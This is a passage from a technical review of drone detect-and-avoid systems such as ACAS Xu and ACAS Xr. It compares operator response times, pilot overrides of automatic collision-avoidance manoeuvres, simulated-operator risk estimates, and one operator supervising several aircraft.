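The operator first notices the alert, interprets it and decides what to do. If there is time, the operator normally asks air traffic control for permission to leave the route, because large uncrewed aircraft mostly fly on instrument flight plans. The operator then enters a command, the radio link carries it to the aircraft, and the aircraft starts to turn or climb.

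Studies usually time several of these stages together, but comparisons within them give some idea of how long each stage takes. In the FAA's 2016 trials, Williams and colleagues found that pilots took an average of 20.1 seconds from alert to manoeuvre with the basic traffic display, 17.6 with bands and 16.6 with the area to avoid. Better guidance therefore saved about three seconds, presumably in interpreting and deciding. Pilots who called the controller before manoeuvring took 18.8 seconds, compared with 16.9 for those who manoeuvred first. This difference is surprisingly small, although faulty equipment lost the voice recordings for 300 of the 1,008 encounters.

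Entering the command can take longer than deciding on it. Pilots at the Predator control station responded in 16.1 seconds on average and those at the Insitu station in 20.9 seconds, partly because the Insitu station took longer to accept a command. NASA had the same problem while preparing its June 2019 simulation of ACAS Xu. In an early test, pilots took 7.4 seconds to respond to a resolution advisory (RA) that commanded a turn, 4.5 seconds for a climb or descent, and 9.1 seconds for both together. The standard calls for a response in five seconds, so NASA had the control station fill in the commanded value.

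The standards for large aircraft allow up to 2.5 seconds of delay from the link and the display. The aircraft takes another ten seconds to turn 30 degrees at 3 degrees per second.

NASA measured response time up to the pilot's first command, while the FAA measured it up to the moment the aircraft began to manoeuvre. Similar averages from the two organisations therefore don't mean that the pilots were equally quick.

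### NASA's simulation of ACAS Xu

In the June 2019 simulation with 16 pilots, four of the six planned conflicts in each flight began with an early alert. The other two began with an RA because the intruder suddenly climbed or descended towards the ownship or appeared on radar at close range. NASA told the pilots to coordinate with the controller before acting on an early alert, but to follow an RA immediately and report it afterwards.

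Monk and colleagues report that operators took about 17 seconds on average to respond to early alerts from ACAS Xu, including time for coordination. Response time did not depend on whether the traffic display shared a screen with the controls or had its own. NASA measured nearly the same time in 2016 with DAIDALUS, so the delay was not specific to ACAS Xu.

Seventeen seconds was usually enough when the intruder broadcast its position. Pilots lost well clear in 5% of the encounters that began with an early alert about such an intruder, compared with 35% when only the radar could detect the intruder. The radar reached 6.7 nautical miles, the intruder came head-on, and the early alert lasted only about 16 seconds before an RA replaced it. In 37 of 65 encounters, the RA arrived before the pilot had manoeuvred. The average response time to these intruders was shorter, at 12.8 seconds, but it excludes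 everyone who was too slow to manoeuvre before the RA.

Most of the losses of well clear were minor. On a scale from 0, where the aircraft stayed well clear, to 100, where they collided, the average in these radar-only encounters was about 5.

The nine losses that followed early alerts about broadcasting intruders are the most informative, because the pilots had time to avoid them. One pilot returned to course too soon, another chose a poor manoeuvre, and a third waited too long for a controller on a congested frequency. The display caused the other six. ACAS Xu produces guidance as safe vertical speeds, but NASA's display converted these into safe altitudes. Guidance to climb faster than 1,500 ft per minute, for example, could appear as a higher altitude that was safe to select. The simulated aircraft climbed at 1,000 ft per minute, so a pilot who selected that altitude would not reach it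 in time. A safety analyst who looked only at the flight paths might have blamed the pilots for these six losses.

### Which commands pilots followed

Once the control station filled in the values, pilots responded to the first RA in 2.9 seconds on average, and 97% of their responses met the five-second requirement. They responded to later RAs in 2.7 seconds, but only 70% of those responses met the stricter limit of 2.5 seconds. Whether they complied at all depended on the type of command:

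| Command | Share that pilots followed |
|---|---|
| First command to turn | 88–98% |
| New heading during a turn | 51% |
| Climb or descend, with no turn | 85% |
| Climb or descend, added to a turn | 96% |
| Turn and climb or descend, issued together | 95% |

The 85% figure is less worrying than it looks because only 14 RAs were purely vertical, and a few of those commanded a climb or descent that the aircraft had already begun.

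The 51% is harder to judge, because pilots who skipped a new heading were still turning in the right direction. RAs with a turn involved four or five target headings on average. The main reason pilots gave for not complying was excessive updates, which they found manageable but undesirable.

An earlier briefing on the same simulation, *ACAS-Xu Run 5 Human-in-the-Loop Sim SC-147 Results Outbrief*, by Monk, Keeler and colleagues, adds that pilots considered the turns larger than necessary. RAs with five or more updates commonly took the aircraft more than 90 degrees off course. A pilot who skipped the later headings may therefore have done so to avoid a detour, as well as because the new number seemed redundant.

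The next software version, Run 5.1, partly fixed this. A NASA researcher flew 12 RAs with it in late 2019. The first new heading came about 11 seconds after the initial command, compared with roughly five seconds in the earlier version, and each RA involved three or four headings. Later updates still arrived every four or five seconds. No pilots took part in this check, so it doesn't show whether compliance would improve.

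### When pilots are not waiting for traffic

NASA's pilots dealt with one conflict after another, and the FAA's 2016 participants knew that every short scenario contained a conflict. Williams designed the 2019 firefighting simulation to find out what happens when pilots are busy with another task. He asked 32 pilots of crewed aircraft to find and photograph burning trees with the simulated aircraft's camera. Five intruders triggered alerts during the flight, but only two required a manoeuvre.

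In one of those two encounters, Williams switched off the voice alert without telling the pilot. Half the pilots had a text box just above the camera picture that flashed a warning. Separately, half had a traffic display with bands and a marked area to avoid, while the other half had only basic traffic information. The table gives the average time from the first alert that required action to the start of the manoeuvre.

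| Traffic display | Alert box near camera picture | With voice alert | Without voice alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 21.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Basic | Yes | 22.2 s | 33.2 s |
| With bands and area to avoid | No | 17.8 s | 46.5 s |
| With bands and area to avoid | Yes | 22.4 s | 22.4 s |

With the voice alert, distracted pilots took 21 seconds to respond on average overall. Williams considers this close to the 20.9 seconds measured in 2016 at the Insitu station and concludes that the standard's alert times need no adjustment. The comparison is loose, because using the 2016 Predator station's 16.1 seconds as the baseline would have made the distracted pilots look slower. Still, the result supports the idea that a busy pilot who hears an alert can respond in roughly the usual time.

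Without the voice alert, the average rose to 40 seconds, and the share of encounters in which pilots lost well clear rose from 28% to 66%. Sixteen pilots each had one encounter with neither the voice alert nor the alert box, and five of them never noticed the intruder. Williams entered 67 seconds for each of these five, just above the longest real response, so the two longest averages in the table understate the delay. When the traffic display also had guidance, the alert box fully made up for the missing voice alert. But each row covers only eight pilots, so small differences between rows mean little.

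Expectation seems to have had more effect on what pilots did first. In the 2016 trials, they manoeuvred before calling the controller in 70% of the encounters with usable recordings. In the firefighting simulation, they called first in 78%. In 41 encounters the alert escalated to a red warning, which pilots were instructed to answer by manoeuvring first and calling afterwards. They still called first in 37 of these, and lost well clear in 25 of the 37.

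When Williams asked participants afterwards, 29 of 32 agreed that a warning requires the pilot to manoeuvre before contacting the controller, so a questionnaire about procedures would not have revealed the problem. He suggests that they had already started talking to the controller during the earlier alert and felt obliged to finish the conversation. The training had not covered breaking off a call. His explanation is speculative, but it fits the sequence of alerts.

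Even these encounters were less unexpected than real ones. The pilots had practised avoiding traffic shortly before the flight, and Williams accepts that the intruders were probably not a complete surprise. An operator who hasn't seen an alert for several days could well do worse.

### A time budget for a small drone

Suppose a small drone detects a light aircraft 800 m away, closing at 70 m/s (about 136 knots). They meet in

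800 / 70 = 11.4 seconds

Operators in the ACAS Xu simulation took an average of 17 seconds to respond to early guidance. An operator who took that long would send the first command when the intruder was already almost 400 m past. The table adds the longest link and display delays that the standards for large aircraft allow, and compares this response with the response to a command that the control station has already filled in.

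| | Early guidance, with coordination | Pre-filled command |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the aircraft meet | 11.4 s | 11.4 s |
| Data reaches the operator's display | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Operator's average response | 17 s | 2.9 s |
| Command reaches the aircraft | 1 s | 1 s |
| Time left for the manoeuvre | None (8.1 s too late) | 6 s |

The six-second figure in the last column is optimistic because it is based on the alert coming at the moment of detection. A drone that accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² moves 36 m in six seconds. If the tracking software needs two seconds to estimate the intruder's path, four seconds remain and the drone moves only 16 m.

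At this range, the pilot also has almost no time to act on early guidance. The intruder crosses the 2,000 ft (610 m) well-clear distance 2.7 seconds after detection, before an average pilot would have sent even a pre-filled command.

By this comparison, an operator whose drone detects an intruder at 800 m would not have time to study the guidance, consult a controller and then fly the manoeuvre. The operator would need 17 seconds, the link and display 2.5 and the manoeuvre six, so the drone would have to detect the intruder at about 1.8 km. That is well beyond the range at which Amazon's sensors reliably detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

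NASA's 17-second figure may not apply to small-drone operators, because NASA's pilots had a large aircraft, instructions to coordinate with controllers and usually enough time to do so. The same pilots responded to RAs in about three seconds. Many small drones fly where no controller separates traffic, so their operators can skip that coordination, though the FAA's recordings suggest that this might save only a couple of seconds. An operator with a hand on a control stick might respond faster than one using a mouse, and one looking at an inspection camera might not respond at all.

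The three-second average should not be applied to small drones either, because it depended on a pre-filled command and on pilots who had faced several conflicts in the same hour. Response times measured in simulators also need to be checked in flight. This was one aim of NASA's (2020) flight-test programme with the TigerShark, an uncrewed aircraft. Its 22 ft wingspan makes it much smaller than an MQ-9 but still far larger than a delivery drone.

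### The simulated operator behind a safety figure

Estimating collision risk requires more encounters than engineers can put a human pilot through, so they simulate the pilot. The estimate then depends on how quickly the simulated pilot responds, which guidance it follows and how often it does nothing.

The last of these matters a great deal. In an invented example, a system has a risk ratio of 0.10 when the operator always responds and of 1 when the operator does not. If the operator misses one alert in twenty, the overall risk ratio is

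0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

The risk is now 45% higher, although the software has not changed.

Stroeve and colleagues first presented their operator model in 2023 and extended it in 2024. The model has 26 adjustable settings, or 40 when it includes random variation. The settings cover how much margin the simulated operator adds to the avoidance bands, how long it waits, how sharply it turns or climbs, and whether it follows horizontal guidance, vertical guidance, both or neither. Another setting makes the operator favour the direction in which the aircraft is already moving.

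Small changes to these settings can reverse a manoeuvre. In one of the paper's examples, the aircraft is descending at 200 ft per minute and the bands cover vertical speeds from a 600 ft per minute descent to a 100 ft per minute climb. To leave the bands, the aircraft must change its vertical speed by 300 ft per minute if it climbs or 400 if it descends faster. An operator with no preference climbs. One with a bias of 200 ft per minute towards continuing the descent descends faster. If that operator also refuses to descend faster than 500 ft per minute, it climbs.

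In the published results, the researchers left out margins and biases and varied only which guidance the operator followed and how long the response took. In each of the 72 encounters, both aircraft had ACAS Xu and would have collided if neither had manoeuvred. The short delay was 4.5 seconds for most updates, including the link delay. The long delay was 14.5 seconds, which included another ten seconds for air traffic control. The table covers operators who followed the early guidance but ignored resolution advisories (RAs).

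| Guidance followed | Delay | Lost well clear, no sensor errors | Lost well clear, with sensor errors | Any NMAC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical | Short | 2.8% | 0.8% | No |
| Vertical only | Short | 12.5% | 4.6% | No |
| Horizontal only | Short | 16.7% | 13.8% | No |
| Horizontal and vertical | Long | 9.7% | 4.2% | Only without errors |
| Vertical only | Long | 23.6% | 13.5% | With and without errors |
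| Horizontal only | Long | 27.8% | 21.4% | Only without errors |

With the same software and encounters and no sensor errors, the share of losses ranged from 2.8% to 27.8% depending on the operator. Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) occurred only with slow operators, and none occurred when those operators also followed RAs. The same system could therefore look dangerous in a study that assumes no response to RAs and very safe in one that assumes a prompt response in both dimensions.

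Sensor errors reduced the losses in every row. One likely reason is that two identical systems with identical operators can keep reacting to each other in step, and a small error in one breaks the pattern, as it did in some of the livelock cases. But for operators who only turned, errors raised the share of runs with an RA from 25% to 35% with the short delay and to 42% with the long one. The quick operators among them also had at least one NMAC when there were sensor errors, even if they followed both the early guidance and the RAs.

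A position error early in an encounter changes the guidance, which changes the manoeuvre and then the next piece of guidance. An engineer therefore can't simulate the encounter without errors and add a safety allowance for them afterwards. For this reason, Stroeve and colleagues included errors in the simulation and ran each encounter ten times.

Their percentages are not forecasts for real operations. The simulated operators ignored right-of-way rules, had no controller watching the traffic and never noticed when a manoeuvre was not working. Unlike real pilots in the FAA and NASA simulations, they also never missed an alert or skipped an update in the guidance they were set to follow. Some of these simplifications make the results too pessimistic and others too optimistic, and only data on real operators could show which effect is larger.

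The same uncertainty affects figures from the system's developers. In 2019 they reported a loss of well clear in about 10% of a large set of encounters, but Stroeve and colleagues point out that the developers' paper does not describe the operator they assumed. It is therefore unclear how much the figure reflects the operator's speed and how much it reflects the difficulty of the encounters.

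## Automatic manoeuvres and the operator's power to override them

An operator may respond too late or miss the alert. One remedy is to let the aircraft fly the manoeuvre itself, but the operator then has to notice when the aircraft is doing the wrong thing and stop it in time.

### Four arrangements and a lost link

Designers can divide the work in four ways, and the choice matters most when the radio link fails.

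| Arrangement | While the link works | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manual execution | The operator flies the manoeuvre | Nobody avoids the traffic, unless the aircraft can switch to an automatic mode |
| Execution on approval | The software proposes a manoeuvre and the operator approves it | The outcome depends on whether an unanswered proposal lapses or takes effect |
| Automatic execution with override | The aircraft manoeuvres and the operator can stop or replace the manoeuvre | The aircraft manoeuvres and nobody can stop it |
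| Automatic execution without override | The aircraft manoeuvres and the operator can only watch | The aircraft manoeuvres and nobody is watching |

An operator cannot override an automatic manoeuvre while the control link is down. These manoeuvres therefore have to be safe enough to fly unsupervised, at least for as long as an outage might last.

Scheff (2018) searched more than 100 regulations, standards and research papers to compile *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)*, an inventory of requirements for NASA. One source, a draft from the RTCA committee that writes the detect-and-avoid standards, has the aircraft follow a resolution advisory (RA) until the operator disengages the automation, the conflict clears, the aircraft enters a region where the system suppresses RAs, or a more urgent alert such as a stall warning sounds. A lost link is not one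 of these conditions, so an aircraft built to that draft would complete the manoeuvre alone if the link were lost. The draft also calls for a way to switch the automatic mode off and on again. The inventory's only advice on overriding a manoeuvre already under way is that designers "consider" including a means to do so. RTCA has revised its main standard since then.

### Twelve helicopter pilots, with and without automation

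The 2023 ACAS Xr study by Smith and colleagues compared manual and automatic RAs most directly. It was part of a programme that assumed a pilot on board with increased automation support, according to NASA's *Hazard Perception & Avoidance (HPA) Assured Vehicle Automation 1 Sim* (2023). The participants therefore sat in a cockpit and experienced no link delay.

The 12 helicopter pilots were all men, with an average age of 56 and about 1,500 hours of civilian helicopter flying. Half knew TCAS II. Each flew ten encounters in which they followed RAs by hand and ten in which the aircraft followed them automatically. In both conditions they had to ignore the early guidance, because acting on it would have prevented most of the RAs. They could act on it in a third set of ten encounters.

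| | Manual RAs | Automatic RAs |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 120 | 120 |
| Time to start the manoeuvre | 2.05 s on average | Within 1 s |
| Lost well clear | 65 | 68 |
| Came within 4,000 ft and 450 ft | 1 | 1 |
| Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) | 0 | 0 |
| Average turn | 95° | 83° |
| Average height change | 606 ft | 631 ft |
| RAs that pilots did not fully follow | 8 | 9 |
| Workload (6 to 42, lower is better) | 12.4 | 11.5 |

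Automation made no visible difference to safety. Pilots lost well clear many times because they were instructed to wait for the resolution advisory (RA). When they could act on the early guidance, they lost well clear in only 9 of 120 encounters.

The pilots turned further than the automation because they turned faster, which led ACAS Xr to issue additional target headings. The pilots still finished about four seconds sooner.

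Automation can still help a remote operator, mainly by reacting faster, although it could save these pilots only about a second. They had a control stick in hand, no other work and an RA in every encounter. Smith and colleagues describe their response times as probably the fastest anyone could reasonably expect with those controls. An operator who has to look up from a camera picture and send a command over a radio link would be slower, so automation would save more time. The study reports only descriptive statistics, and the simulator supplied perfect position data.

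Seven of the 12 pilots preferred automatic RAs and five preferred manual ones. Twelve coin tosses produce at least seven heads nearly 40% of the time, so this split is weak evidence of what helicopter pilots in general would choose. The automation also never failed during the study, which probably made the pilots like it more.

### Why pilots departed from commands

Across all three conditions, pilots deliberately departed from 20 RAs. Their reasons differ in how much the pilot knew that the software did not.

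| What the pilot did | Cases | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Levelled off or climbed during a descend command | 10 | The ground seemed too close |
| Stopped following a turn that continued or kept updating | 3 | The aircraft seemed to have turned enough |
| Climbed or descended instead of turning | 3 | A vertical manoeuvre seemed more effective |
| Returned to course before the RA ended | 2 | No reason reported |
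| Ignored a climb or descent added to a turn | 2 | No reason reported |

The ten terrain cases are the clearest argument for an override. This version of ACAS Xr had no terrain or obstacle data, so it could command a descent without accounting for the ground, which the pilots could see through the simulator's windows. In the automatic condition, the pilots disengaged the RA in 8 of 120 encounters, again mostly because of terrain.

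The pilots who substituted a climb or descent for a turn also had a reasonable argument, because the commanded turn would sometimes have taken them in the same direction as the intruder and prolonged the encounter. Eight of the 12 pilots thought ACAS Xr relied too heavily on turns.

Stopping a turn early is harder to justify. On average, the first target heading required a turn of about 64 degrees and the last about 111 degrees, so a pilot who stopped at the first target would have made little more than half the turn the software eventually commanded. The later targets may have been excessive, as most of the pilots believed, but a pilot has no easy way to check mid-turn.

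None of the 20 departures led to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), but neither did any of the encounters in which pilots complied. The lack of NMACs therefore does not show that all the departures were good decisions.

### The automatic return to course

Pilots disengaged the automatic return to course in 14 of 120 encounters, compared with 8 for the avoidance manoeuvre. They also rated the return less effective (3.58 out of 5, compared with 4.00) and somewhat riskier.

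ACAS Xr generated the avoidance manoeuvre. The return followed NASA's much simpler rule, under which the autopilot re-engaged five seconds after the bands disappeared, without any check that the path back was clear.

Most of the trouble came from the direction the autopilot turned to get back on course. If an aircraft flying north has turned right to avoid an intruder and now points east, the shorter turn back is to the left. In some encounters the autopilot instead kept turning right, through south and west, to complete a full circle. With certain geometries this would have put the aircraft back on a collision course with the intruder it had just avoided, and pilots who saw this coming took over from the autopilot.

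Smith and colleagues conclude that the simple logic largely avoided new conflicts. This is difficult to judge because nobody knows how many of the 14 returns would have caused a conflict if the pilots had not intervened.

Returning to course manually was not reliably safer. In the whole study, four encounters ended with the intruder within 4,000 ft horizontally and 450 ft vertically, and in all four a pilot had tried to return to course too early. One was in the automatic condition, where the pilot had presumably taken over from software that would have waited longer.

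Designers had little existing work on automatic returns to draw on. Scheff's inventory lists no source for how an aircraft should determine its return manoeuvre, and very few of the suppliers interviewed were working on automatic returns.

### When the automation failed silently

NASA had already tested what happens when the automation does not work. In *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results* (Rorie, Sadler and colleagues, 2019), five active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft, with an average age of 29, flew a simulated MQ-9 from a ground station. The researchers scripted the resolution advisories instead of running the real ACAS Xu software. Pilots flew one trial by hand and three with automatic avoidance, two of which also had an automatic return.

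The researchers also introduced failures in which the display showed that the automation had engaged, but the aircraft did not manoeuvre and there was no alert. The pilot had to notice the failure, disengage the automation and enter the command by hand. Pilots were relatively slow to notice, as the experiment plan, *Automatic Execution of Collision Avoidance and Return to Course Analysis* (Sadler, 2019), had predicted.

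| Average time after the RA | Manual flight | After a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's first response | 2.2 s | 8.7 s |
| Aircraft's response | 6.1 s | 14.9 s |

Pilots took 6.5 seconds to notice the failure. Another 6.2 seconds passed between their first action and the aircraft's response, compared with 3.9 seconds in manual flight. The override's design probably caused the extra 2.3 seconds. While the automation was engaged, pilots could not enter a command in the dimension it was using. During an automatic turn, for example, they could change altitude but not heading. They had to click "Disengage" before they could enter a new heading.

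The researchers had added this lock so that nobody would contradict an RA by accident. Four of the five pilots found the two steps too cumbersome and wanted any new command to act as an override. One complained of "being locked out". Both positions are reasonable, because a lock prevents some mistaken overrides but also delays justified ones. In this test, the justified overrides took almost 15 seconds, about half the time between an RA and the closest point of approach (CPA).

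Pilots in service might take longer still, because these five had no other tasks or background traffic, and the repeated failures gave them reason to watch for the next one. The averages are also rough because they come from only five people.

All five pilots nevertheless considered the automation useful. In a later paper on what appears to be the same group, *Display and Automation Considerations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu*, Sadler, Rorie and colleagues (2020) report that three of the five were highly comfortable with automatic avoidance and four with the automatic return.

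The return caused a problem with air traffic control because the aircraft turned back as soon as the RA ended, while pilots took four to eight seconds to notice that it had ended and contact the controller. Rorie and colleagues suggested that the aircraft could wait for the pilot's approval before returning. This would suit controlled airspace, but if the link failed during the wait, the aircraft would need another rule for returning to its route.

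### Terrain data did not end the disagreement

Terrain was the main reason for overriding ACAS Xr, but a follow-up simulation suggests that giving the software terrain data would not solve the problem. In *Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2023) had six helicopter pilots fly RAs by hand in a full-motion simulator. The pilots flew 60 encounters each, in cruise, in a near-hover at 10 knots and on approach to landing.

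They used two configurations of ACAS Xr. The one for pilots on board suppressed descend commands below 750 ft above the ground. The one designed mainly for remote pilots had no fixed limit and treated the ground as another intruder, which the aircraft could approach fairly closely.

In the hover encounters, pilots failed to comply fully with 46% of resolution advisories from the remote-pilot configuration, compared with 13% from the other configuration. In every remote-pilot case of non-compliance, the pilot levelled off or climbed during a descend command because the ground was close. The software already took the ground into account, but the pilots wanted a larger margin than its designers had chosen.

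The cruder rule, a fixed cut-off, produced no such refusals, and neither configuration had a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in hover. Pilots may find it easier to accept a limit they can remember than a margin that the software recalculates, but the study did not test this explanation. A remote operator who cannot see the ground approaching might have complied more often.

On approach, pilots also did not fully comply with 18% of RAs from the remote-pilot configuration, usually because they climbed or descended when told to fly level. A level-off command can be correct if the aircraft will pass safely at that height, but it can look like doing nothing to a pilot watching the intruder approach.

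### In flight, nobody overrode a command

In the first flight tests of ACAS Xr, by contrast, two NASA test pilots never overrode an RA. NASA, the helicopter manufacturer Sikorsky and the US defence research agency DARPA flew two crewed helicopters against each other over Long Island Sound in October 2023. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports 33 planned encounters, in about a dozen of which the aircraft was set to fly the RAs automatically. The test pilots took turns in the helicopter with ACAS Xr, each accompanied by a Sikorsky safety pilot.

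They did consider three of the RAs unacceptable. One turned the helicopter through 122 degrees, partly in the same direction as the intruder. In the other two, a climb command changed to a level-off after a few seconds and then back to a climb, which made ACAS Xr seem unreliable.

The pilots had several reasons to let these commands run. The tests took place no lower than 1,500 ft, so terrain was never a concern. The planned paths kept the helicopters apart even if nobody manoeuvred. The pilots could also see the other helicopter, and Rorie and Smith suggest that the formality of a flight test may have discouraged them from intervening. The lack of overrides is therefore weak evidence that pilots would accept the same commands in ordinary service.

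Someone outside the cockpit intervened once, when the test conductor ended a head-on encounter. ACAS Xr had commanded a descent and then instructed the pilot to level off while the intruder was still descending towards the same height.

The automation also made one clear error. ACAS Xr commanded a turn combined with a vertical manoeuvre, then withdrew the turn command, but the helicopter kept turning. The fault was in separate software that translated RAs into flight paths for the autopilot. The pilot noticed the problem and reported it by radio, and the engineers quickly identified a fix.

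In this failure the helicopter kept turning after its command had ended, whereas the aircraft in the 2019 simulation did nothing. For the first few seconds, the continued turn looks exactly like the completion of a sound manoeuvre. The pilot on board could feel the turn and look outside, but a remote operator would have to compare the heading with the latest command to notice the failure.

### How early should the aircraft take over?

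An automatic system also needs a rule for when to take over if the operator has not acted. *Detect and Avoid (DAA) Automation Maneuver Study* (Bartik, Darrah and colleagues, 2017), conducted for the US Air Force, compared early and late takeovers. The participants were 16 pilots of Global Hawk, Predator or Reaper aircraft and six pilots of crewed aircraft. Each flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft at 12,000 ft in six trials of six minutes.

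The display suggested manoeuvres, and the pilot could act at any time. If the pilot did not resolve the conflict, an algorithm called JOCA (Jointly Optimal Conflict Avoidance) took control. In half the trials it did so to prevent a loss of well clear, and in the other half only to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

Aircraft lost well clear in 13.6% of the 132 trials, with no significant difference between the two settings, perhaps because the pilots usually manoeuvred before the software would have. Losses were significantly shorter with the early takeover, but only about 18 trials included a loss.

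Twelve pilots preferred the late takeover and eight the early one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pilots complained that the automatic manoeuvre came too late, and one wrote that the system made good decisions, "just not timely". They may have wanted to stay in control for as long as possible but also to get prompt help once they gave up control, and a single takeover threshold cannot provide both.

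In five of the six encounters, the JOCA software manoeuvred in the same direction as the pilots. When two intruders approached from the same side, for example, half of the 20 pilots who responded climbed 500 ft, and JOCA made the same climb while turning slightly right.

A countdown showed the pilot when the software would take control. Further messages announced the avoidance manoeuvre, the return to course and its completion, and a line from the aircraft's nose showed where it would go. Most pilots rated these features extremely useful. They also wanted to know which manoeuvre was coming and to have a button to start it before the countdown ended.

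With that button, the design would become a form of execution on approval in which the system treats the lack of a response as approval. This is a sensible way to handle a lost link, provided the countdown runs on the aircraft. If it ran at the ground station, the command to start the manoeuvre would have to cross the failed link.

### An override over a delayed link

A remote operator always sees the manoeuvre late and always intervenes late. Scheff's inventory includes a rule from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that takes this into account. If a design lets the pilot intervene, the warning time has to cover noticing the alert, choosing a response, starting it and the round trip over the link. With the manoeuvre itself added, the condition is

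t_warning ≥ t_down + t_operator + t_up + t_manoeuvre

where t_down is the time for data to reach the operator's screen and t_up the time for a command to reach the aircraft. When less time than this remains, the operator can still press the override button, but the new manoeuvre will come too late.

The five-pilot test gives a rough idea of the numbers. With the 1.5 seconds down and one second up that the standards for large aircraft allow, and an operator who needs 8.7 seconds to notice that something is wrong and respond, a one-step override reaches the aircraft after

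1.5 + 8.7 + 1 = 11.2 seconds

By the time the override arrives, an aircraft turning the wrong way at 3 degrees per second has turned about 34 degrees. In the earlier example of a small drone that detects a light aircraft at 800 m, the two meet after 11.4 seconds, so the override would arrive 0.2 seconds before they met. The 8.7 seconds come from pilots of a large simulated aircraft who had to notice that it was not manoeuvring. The figure for a drone that moves the wrong way could be shorter or longer, but it would have to be several seconds shorter for the override to help.

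Delay can also make an override cancel a different command from the one the operator meant to cancel. ACAS X re-evaluates its command every second, so with 2.5 seconds of delay the command may have changed two or three times between the moment shown on the operator's display and the moment the override reaches the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft is climbing towards an intruder that has just started to climb too. The operator presses the override, but the software has meanwhile reversed to a descent. If the override simply disengages the automation, it will cancel the descent that was correcting the problem.

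The large-aircraft standards leave early guidance to the operator and make automation optional for the resolution advisory (RA). This division works less well for a small drone with short-range sensors, which may detect other aircraft too late for there to be an early phase. The operator's useful decisions then come before the encounter, such as whether to fly there at all, or after it, when the drone returns to its route.

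### When an override helps and when it harms

Whether an override improves safety depends on how often the automatic manoeuvre is wrong as well as on the operator's judgement. Take 10,000 automatic manoeuvres, of which 1% are unsafe, and an operator who stops 80% of the unsafe ones but also 5% of the sound ones. These rates are made up, but the pattern is general:

| | Manoeuvres | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
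| Unsafe | 100 | 80 |
| Sound | 9,900 | 495 |

About six out of seven overrides cancel a sound manoeuvre, even though the operator's judgement is right far more often than not. The override still reduces total risk if cancelling a sound manoeuvre is, on average, less than about one-sixth as harmful as letting an unsafe one continue. As the software improves, unsafe manoeuvres become rarer, so this condition becomes harder to meet.

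Operators do best when they have information that the software lacks. The clearest example is the pilots who levelled off above terrain that ACAS Xr did not account for, followed by those who stopped the autopilot from circling back towards the intruder. A drone operator has the same advantage when they know of a new crane beside the route, or notice that the aircraft has not moved although the display shows it manoeuvring.

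An operator who has the same information as the software but dislikes its choice of manoeuvre has a weaker case for overriding it. A turn towards the intruder may be the shortest way round it, and a turn that seems large enough may be too small. Stopping a manoeuvre halfway can be worse than completing it or never starting it, because the aircraft has left its old path without reaching the new one.

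Terrain is also a less obvious reason to override on a small drone than in a helicopter, where a pilot who refuses to descend protects the people on board. ACAS sXu is designed to prioritise avoiding aircraft over avoiding the ground, so an operator who stops the descent to save the drone could put it back in the path of a helicopter. Stopping the descent could still be right if there were people directly below, which the operator might know but the software would have no data on.

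Before overriding a manoeuvre because the track seems false, the operator has to be sure that no aircraft is there. An empty patch on the map is poor evidence of that, because the drone's own sensors may have found an ultralight that broadcasts nothing. A known mast at exactly the reported position is much better evidence. None of the studies described here tested whether operators can tell a false track from a real one. If the manoeuvre is taking the drone into clear air, letting it finish adds a few seconds of flight, while overriding it when the aircraft is real could cause a collision.

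## One operator supervising many aircraft

An operator has to be looking at an aircraft to decide whether to override its manoeuvre. With twenty aircraft, the operator first has to find the right one, and by then the manoeuvre may be over.

US rules currently let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for controlling teams of aircraft. Some delivery companies already operate many more aircraft per pilot. Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, has pilots in Palo Alto and Dallas-Fort Worth who oversee many simultaneous flights across whole service areas. Wing says individual flights need no human interaction.

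### Divided attention and overlapping alerts

Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* illustrates divided attention with a simulated wildfire in which one operator supervises four aircraft. While the operator is steering one away from a possible collision, the coordinator of the firefighting aircraft radios an order, which the operator hears but can't make out.

Alerts also begin to coincide as the fleet grows. Suppose each of N aircraft raises an alert a times per flight hour, and each alert occupies the operator for t hours. The chance that another alert starts while the operator is dealing with one is roughly

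p = 1 − exp(−N a t)

The table uses invented values of one alert per ten flight hours and 30 seconds per alert.

| Aircraft | Alerts per hour | Chance that another alert interrupts | Time between overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 480 hours |
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | 30 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 8% | 75 minutes |

A fleet 20 times larger has nearly 400 times as many overlaps, because there are more alerts and each is more likely to be interrupted by another. The formula underestimates overlaps because it assumes that alerts are independent, whereas a single helicopter crossing a delivery area could set off alerts on several drones within a minute.

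Some manoeuvres will be over before the operator gets to them. Amazon's drone starts returning to its route after 20 seconds, so an operator who spends 30 seconds on another aircraft would find the drone already heading back, with no sign of why it had left.

### NASA's test with one, three and five aircraft

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested how well pilots cope with flying several aircraft themselves. In this NASA simulation, active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft controlled one, three and five simulated MQ-9 Reapers for 40 minutes each. The paper gives the number of pilots as 16 in its abstract but 15 in its method section, and 15 fits the six conflicts per pilot and the maximum of 90 conflicts in each condition.

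The aircraft flew at 5,000 to 12,000 ft, and NASA's DAIDALUS software provided alerts and avoidance bands. Besides avoiding traffic, the pilots had to send aircraft to circle marked areas for four or five minutes each and complete checklists. Twice in each run, they had to divert the only aircraft with a camera to an urgent search.

The traffic map showed alerts for one aircraft at a time. Small panels at the top of the screen, one for each aircraft, showed alert status and avoidance guidance. To steer an aircraft that was not on the map, the pilot first had to click on its panel.

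| | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost well clear | 0 of 86 conflicts | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
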